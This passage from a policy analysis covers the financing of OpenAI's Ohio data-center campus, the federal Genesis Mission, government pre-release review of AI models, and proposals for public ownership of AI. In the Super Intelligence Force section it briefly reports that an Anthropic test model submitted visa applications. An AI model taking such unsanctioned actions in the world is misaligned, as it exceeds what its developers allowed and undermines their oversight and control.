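The government is also speeding up permitting. In June 2026 the project joined FAST-41, a federal program that sets a public timetable for environmental reviews and coordinates the agencies involved. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes the project as a "frontier training AI data center" and names the Army Corps of Engineers as lead agency. The Corps ran construction for the Manhattan Project, but in Ohio it reviews another party's plans. FAST-41 does not waive any environmental law, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. In July, Ohio's environmental agency reportedly judged one of the project's water filings incomplete and asked for more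 information on wetlands and endangered species.

The largest public contribution is the power supply, which Japan is funding. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods, and $33.3 billion of that is for 9.2 GW of gas power in Pike County. Greg Auclair of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Japan would not have taken part without US pressure and that its taxpayers gain nothing from the plant.

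The US government is apparently going to own the plant. A SoftBank spokesperson confirmed that Japan would invest while the United States built and owned the infrastructure, according to Switchgear Magazine (2026), which summarized a Cleveland.com report. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* also names the government as owner. The Energy Department, however, described SoftBank and SB Energy as the builders and did not mention ownership. The Commerce Department had said in February that SB Energy would operate the plant, according to Power Magazine. A government-owned plant with a private operator would fit all these accounts. It has a wartime precedent in the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that supplied electricity to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

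Most of the 9.2 GW is still only planned. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reported that Ohio regulators were considering a first plant of 1.7 GW in November 2026. It estimated that the initial phase could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Energy analysts had warned in the spring that the whole project could fail, according to Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*.

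SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032, and it pays only for capacity that SB Energy has finished. It plans to train models and serve customers there, as at Abilene. The federal government has endorsed the project, made it easier to carry out and probably agreed to own its power plants, but it has no announced role in deciding what OpenAI trains there.

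### Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI has no credit rating strong enough to reassure the lenders that an 8 GW campus needs, so Nvidia provided the kind of backstop that Friar had described. Nvidia (2026) disclosed guarantees capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW, which SB Energy will build in nine phases. The guarantees cover "land, power, and shell", meaning the site, its electricity and the buildings, but not the chips. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on a finished phase begins, then shrinks over the 20-year term. It ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

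Suppose OpenAI becomes insolvent a few years into the lease on one phase, when Nvidia still guarantees a value of $10 billion (an invented figure). SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price. If it finds one, Nvidia pays nothing. Otherwise, SB Energy tries to sell. If the best offer is $6 billion, Nvidia pays the $4 billion difference. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for such payments, but an insolvent company can repay very little. If creditors recover 10% of what they are owed, Nvidia gets back $400 million and loses $3.6 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease and look for a tenant later.

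Nvidia would therefore have to pay the full $105 billion only if things went very badly across the site. It made a profit of $59.7 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, and at that rate it could cover the maximum with less than two quarters' profits. But OpenAI would be most likely to default during a slump in demand for AI. Other tenants would then be scarce, buyers would offer less, and Nvidia's own profits would be falling just as its guarantees came due.

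In return, the guaranteed part of the site will use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively, and Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of them could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) warned in July, when the reported guarantee was $250 billion, that such arrangements could put the wider financial system at risk. In a circular deal, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products, so sales can look stronger than independent demand would support. After the final terms came out, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) raised the same concern about artificial demand for chips.

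Nvidia says the financing isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That argument holds as long as OpenAI pays, but the guarantee exists because lenders doubted that it would. Nvidia itself writes that some AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. Morningstar's *Nvidia* is more favorable to the reported deal and predicts that such backstops will help Nvidia sell more equipment and encourage wider use of AI. If that demand proves real, the circular financing will have done no harm.

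### What Pike County would give up

The county is negotiating a smaller deal that affects taxpayers more directly. On November 18, 2026, its commissioners approved a non-binding list of terms that negotiators had finished at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The county's lawyer told the meeting that no money would arrive until both sides signed a definitive agreement. Six days later, about 100 residents came to a public forum on the terms, and many had complaints.

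The main exchange in the draft published by Pike County (2026) is simple. Each data center building would be exempt from all property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay about $5.41 million per operating building per year, plus $120 million in early installments between signing and September 2029:

17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million ≈ $1.38 billion

$1.38 billion + $120 million = $1.5 billion

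Schools, townships and other local bodies would share the money. If SB Energy built only five buildings, the annual payments would total about $406 million over 15 years, though the early $120 million would be due regardless. The exemption would not cover the power plants. Other parts of the package, mostly a guaranteed minimum of local sales tax, would bring the total to between $3 billion and $4 billion, but the two sides had not agreed on all of them.

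Whether $1.5 billion is a good price depends on how much tax the county would otherwise collect. The sum averages about $5.9 million per building per year. If property tax were 1.5% of a building's value (a rate chosen for illustration), that would be the normal bill for a building worth about $390 million. The owner of a $2 billion building would normally owe $30 million a year, so the exemption would save that owner about $24 million a year. The county could argue, as defenders of such deals usually do, that without the exemption SB Energy might build elsewhere and pay it nothing. That claim is hard to test, but SB Energy would have trouble moving once it had a federal lease, a power supply and a tenant tied to this site.

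In August OpenAI had told Ohioans that the project's property taxes would mainly support public schools. Under the draft, payments in lieu of tax would replace most of those taxes for 15 years. Schools would still receive a share, but it would no longer rise with the value of the buildings.

### How private losses could become public

OpenAI's spending commitments far exceed its revenue. In November 2025 Altman said it had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years and had annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. Altman expected sales to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI can also slow some of its spending, since in Ohio it owes nothing on unfinished buildings. The plan still depends on years of very fast growth or on investors willing to cover the gap.

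If the growth fell short, private companies and investors would take the first losses. OpenAI's shareholders would lose their investment, and SB Energy and its lenders would have empty or half-finished buildings. Nvidia would pay out on the finished ones. The US government has not guaranteed any of this.

Some losses would reach the public anyway. If the government owns the gas plants, it will own a power supply sized for one customer. It could sell some of the electricity to the grid, but probably not all 9.2 GW at once or at the planned price. Japan's public lenders would share the loss. Pike County would stop receiving annual payments for buildings that stopped operating, and it would already have widened roads and hired staff that the campus no longer needed.

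Political pressure for a rescue would be harder to predict. Warren wrote to OpenAI that its web of debt and circular spending might have created systemic risk, and that the company might be preparing to seek government guarantees. Investors can count on government support even without a formal guarantee. For decades, officials said the federal government did not guarantee the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance American mortgages. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates, and the government took over both in September 2008.

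Sacks had a reasonable answer to this. Fannie and Freddie were hard to replace in the middle of a housing crash, whereas a rival could take over OpenAI's customers within weeks. But the rival would not take over OpenAI's debts, and if those were spread widely among banks, insurers and pension funds, a future administration might rescue the lenders even while letting OpenAI fail. Sacks could not bind that administration, and the larger the buildout grows, the less investors will believe a promise to let it collapse.

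### Subsidy and concentrated power

Critics on the left say that Washington is already bailing out AI companies. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this argument in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, citing regulatory changes and public funds. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has long warned that a few technology companies control the computing power and data that AI depends on. Together, the two arguments imply that public help for the largest projects strengthens companies that are already too powerful, whether or not any of them fails.

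The PORTS-Pike campus partly supports this critique. One company will rent it, one will supply nearly all the chips for at least the first half, and few competitors could use federal help on that scale. The critique fits the Ohio land lease and gas plants, which serve a single campus, better than it fits faster permits or a tax credit. Any developer with a qualifying project can apply for faster permits, and a tax credit would be open to OpenAI's rivals, although it would pay the most to whoever builds the most.

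The administration defends the project as a way to win the AI race without charging households for it. SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio are spending $4.2 billion on transmission lines, at no cost to the public according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), and spare electricity is to go to the grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the government as "leveraging its assets" to create jobs and add electricity. OpenAI promises 2,500 permanent jobs and says that most people who use its products pay nothing for them. These would be real benefits, but they don't answer an objection about who holds power. A firm public claim on some of the computing capacity would come closer, but so far the Energy Department has said only that the campus "could" support research in areas such as fusion and national security.

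Money for AI companies has been more contentious in Congress than permits. Warren opposed both the tax credit and loan guarantees. Dave Taylor, the Republican who represents Pike County, welcomed the $33 billion investment and thanked the administration for it. Lehane endorsed the SPEED Act in his letter. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, had introduced that bill to shorten environmental reviews.

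## What the government runs, controls or might own

The government runs one large AI program of its own, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump likened to the Manhattan Project when he created it by executive order in November 2025. Two Manhattan Project sites, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, are among the 17 national laboratories taking part.

### How the Genesis Mission works

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform". This single secure system would give researchers access to the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would also train AI models for particular sciences. In materials research, for instance, a model might propose a new alloy, software agents would simulate it, a robotic laboratory would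 make and measure a sample, and the result would go back into the model.

The Department of Energy began work on the platform in December 2025 with more than $320 million in awards, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The order gave the department until August 21, 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, if funding was available.

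On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy chose its first 278 research projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that about $293 million was available, or roughly $1 million per project. The department could still cancel any award during negotiations.

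The same day, the White House announced a much larger sum, more than $5 billion. It covers contributions from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so it is not the budget of the 278 projects and may not all be new spending. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 scientific challenges, including treating childhood cancers, running the power grid, designing parts for nuclear weapons and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source.

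Companies mostly act as suppliers. The Department of Energy (2026) counted 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies in the mission's consortium, and said its members had committed more than $800 million in computing, cloud credits, access to AI models, expertise and cash. Japan has also joined the mission. Japan and the United States each plan to spend $500 million over five years on joint research, if their legislatures provide the money.

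### Is it a Manhattan Project?

Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project more closely than Stargate does in its funding and ownership. Taxpayers provide most of the money. The government owns the national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them, an arrangement that dates from the war. It is less clear who will own the discoveries. The order requires the Energy Department to write rules on patents, licenses and trade secrets, including rules for inventions from experiments run by AI. Unlike Du Pont, a company that joins Genesis may keep part of what it helps produce, and it keeps the AI models it brings.

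The government also formally directs the Genesis Mission. The president's science adviser leads it and the energy secretary carries it out. But they direct it much as a research agency would, by naming broad problems and choosing among proposals. General Groves had one product to deliver and could order any part of the Manhattan Project to serve it. Under Genesis, a university team working on fusion and another team studying crops are not working toward a common product.

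The comparison fails because no part of the Genesis Mission has general intelligence as its goal. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering. The order calls for faster "AI development" and for models of specific sciences, but it never mentions AGI. Two parts of the mission could still contribute to AGI indirectly. One is the work on AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, since a system that could do this in every field would meet many definitions of AGI. The other is an effort to design more efficient chips, which would make training cheaper for everyone.

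The government's vocabulary has made this harder to see. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left legal definitions unchanged. "It's not artificial, it's super," Trump explained in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government declares a "race for Super Intelligence", calls Genesis the flagship "SI-for-Science" program, and offers a Presidential SI Challenge for schoolchildren. Anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence would take that race as a technical goal.

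Genesis is also small beside Stargate. The full $5 billion is 1% of the sum Stargate's partners promised, and less than a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates the Abilene campus cost. Computing power is a slightly fairer measure than money, because Genesis uses laboratories and supercomputers that taxpayers had already bought. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip is roughly as powerful as two and a half of the older H100s, so Solstice would have about a quarter of Abilene's capacity, and scientists in many fields would share it. The government could train a decent model on Solstice, but it would struggle to keep up with companies that have several larger machines.

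### Control without funding

The government has more influence over AGI through companies it doesn't fund. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls the arrangement voluntary and says it authorizes no mandatory license.

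Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even when both parties are in the United States. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check its users' nationalities. Lawfare reported that the models returned on July 1.

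OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was waiting for government approval by the end of June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary program had become mandatory preapproval. The foundation is generally friendly to the technology industry, and the liberal Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That paper added that the administration had reportedly finished its framework in August but declined to publish it.

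The legal basis for all this is weak. Just Security argued that a mandatory permit would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it. But a company that won such a case could still lose months of sales and endanger its other business with the government, so it has reason to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a developer could still decline to take part, or the test could miss a dangerous model. For example, a test of hacking ability might pass a model that was poor at cyberattacks but very good at biology.

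The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, has much weaker powers than the AGI program command its name suggests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has no authority from Congress, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

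The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its leaders commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, and began planning a system for labs to report breaches and misbehavior. They discussed no new laws or rules. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force also oversees an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding".

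These powers amount to a veto over release. The government has delayed models and taken them off the market, and it can ask what went wrong after an accident. It has not told a company to build AGI, chosen what a company trains, or merged one research program with another. Delaying releases also works against the commission's 2024 proposal, which was meant to speed up AGI. Axios' *AI+ Government* called these interventions in single companies, made without clear rules, a "shadow AI policy." A national program would need a more predictable policy, because a company that doesn't know when it may sell its next model will find it harder to borrow for the data centers that train the following one.

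### Proposals for public shares

Ownership would give the public a claim on the profits. In 2026 Trump spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, OpenAI proposed a fund that would hold company equity, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed his own plan. Any effect beyond changing who profits would depend on who holds the shares, how they vote and who paid for them.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel was already due to receive. The Commerce Department holds the shares, but it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Taxpayers gain or lose with the share price. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government a large asset but almost no say over what OpenAI trains.

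A fund like the one OpenAI suggested would give politicians less direct control over the shares. If companies donated the equity, the public would risk none of its own money, and existing shareholders would bear the cost by receiving a smaller share of the profits. If the fund bought equity at market prices, taxpayers could lose heavily in a crash. Either way, non-voting shares would give the public income and leave the company's managers in charge, which may be why the idea appeals to a company as well as to its critics.

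Sanders has long argued that ownership should bring power. In his 2019 presidential campaign, he proposed that large companies transfer at least 20% of their stock to funds controlled by their workers, who would also elect 45% of the directors. At an AI lab, a bloc of that size could press for a delay or a safety test that other shareholders opposed, but it could also press for a faster release, because the workers' wealth would depend on the share price. If publicly owned shares carried votes, their effect would depend on who cast them. A president who could vote a large stake in every leading lab would have a great deal of power over what people read and ask.

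The usual objection is that a state with shares to protect would regulate less strictly. Suppose the government owned 10% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a safety rule cut that value by 5%, or $50 billion. The public would lose $5 billion on its shares. But if the fall reflected lower future profits, and the company paid the full 21% corporate tax, the Treasury would already lose about $13 billion in future tax:

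$50 billion ÷ 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ $13.3 billion

So the government already has a bigger interest in the company's profits, through taxes, than a 10% stake would add. Hardly anyone would notice the lost tax, but the stake would make losses more visible, because newspapers would report the $5 billion loss the next morning and name the official responsible.

The record of state shareholding is mixed. The US government owned about 61% of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009. In 2010 safety regulators declined to investigate airbags that failed to inflate in GM cars, a fault later traced to an ignition switch that killed more than 100 people. The government's stake may not explain that decision, because the regulators had made the same one in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and has taxed emissions from offshore drilling since 1991.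 A state seems able to regulate what it owns if different officials handle ownership and regulation and the rules are in place before the money arrives, but the United States has not yet written most of its rules for AI.

The objection about rescues is stronger. Rating agencies commonly give state-owned companies better credit ratings because they expect the state to rescue them. A public stake in OpenAI could therefore lower its borrowing costs much as the disputed federal "backstop" would have done, without Congress voting on a guarantee. A small stake spread across the whole industry would carry less of this risk, because the fund could survive the failure of any one company. Governments also rescue companies in which they own nothing, however, and the United States acquired its shares in GM and the insurer AIG by rescuing them.

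### A "CERN for AI"

Governments could also build AI themselves, alone or together. The most commonly cited model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members own it jointly, pay according to national income, and have one vote each on its council. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in 2024 that a European "CERN for AI" would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is only a little more than the cost of Stargate's Abilene site, and a group of rich countries could afford it.

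CERN is an awkward model for AGI, though. Countries pooled their money for particle accelerators because no company would ever build one, whereas private companies already spend far more on AI than the proposed laboratory would. CERN also publishes its results. If an AGI laboratory published the weights of a model able to design weapons, everyone would have them, but keeping them secret would sacrifice much of what scientists like about CERN. In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a pilot it had promoted as a CERN for AI, with only €107 million. It has also planned a €20 billion fund for large AI data centers, but the fund relies on private operators and is meant to serve industry as well as researchers.

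### One lab for the world, or an American-led one

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Member states would fund it, secure it heavily, share its benefits and ban advanced AI development everywhere else, but they would not restrict narrower AI. This would directly address the race that Katzke and Futerman describe, since no member would have to fear that another was about to win.

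The ban is the difficult part, and the three set aside whether it is politically feasible. The United States and China would both have to shut down their largest technology companies' most valuable projects, then trust inspectors to find any that continued in secret. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about unchecked power in a single Western project applies even more strongly to a single project for the whole world. By late 2026 no government had set up anything like MAGIC.

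In 2025, Hadshar and William MacAskill, also of Forethought, suggested a less demanding model based on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under temporary agreements that gave members votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created for the purpose, held 61% of the votes. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. An AGI project like this could start quickly under American leadership, let allies invest, and leave the harder bargaining about control until later.

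The United States accepted the lower cap partly because it wanted other countries to use and pay for the network. It might be less willing to give up votes over a technology that could make it militarily dominant, and allies who joined early would have little recourse if it refused. Intelsat also had a rival in Intersputnik, the satellite organization the Soviet Union set up in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but a Western AGI consortium that excluded China might provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. Like MAGIC, the consortium remains a proposal.

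### Public models and public computing

Some governments have built publicly owned AI without trying to be first. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are all open. The US Department of Energy has also released open-weight models for science, which anyone can download and adapt. Outside researchers can study how such models work, and no company can withdraw them or raise their price, but governments also can't recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

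The American plan for public computing is the National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers access to chips and data they can't afford. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later. At about $430 million a year, the full version would take more than 70 years to spend what Abilene cost. It could not compete with OpenAI to build AGI, but it could pay for independent people to test the models that OpenAI and its rivals release. The government will need such people if it keeps deciding which models may reach the market.
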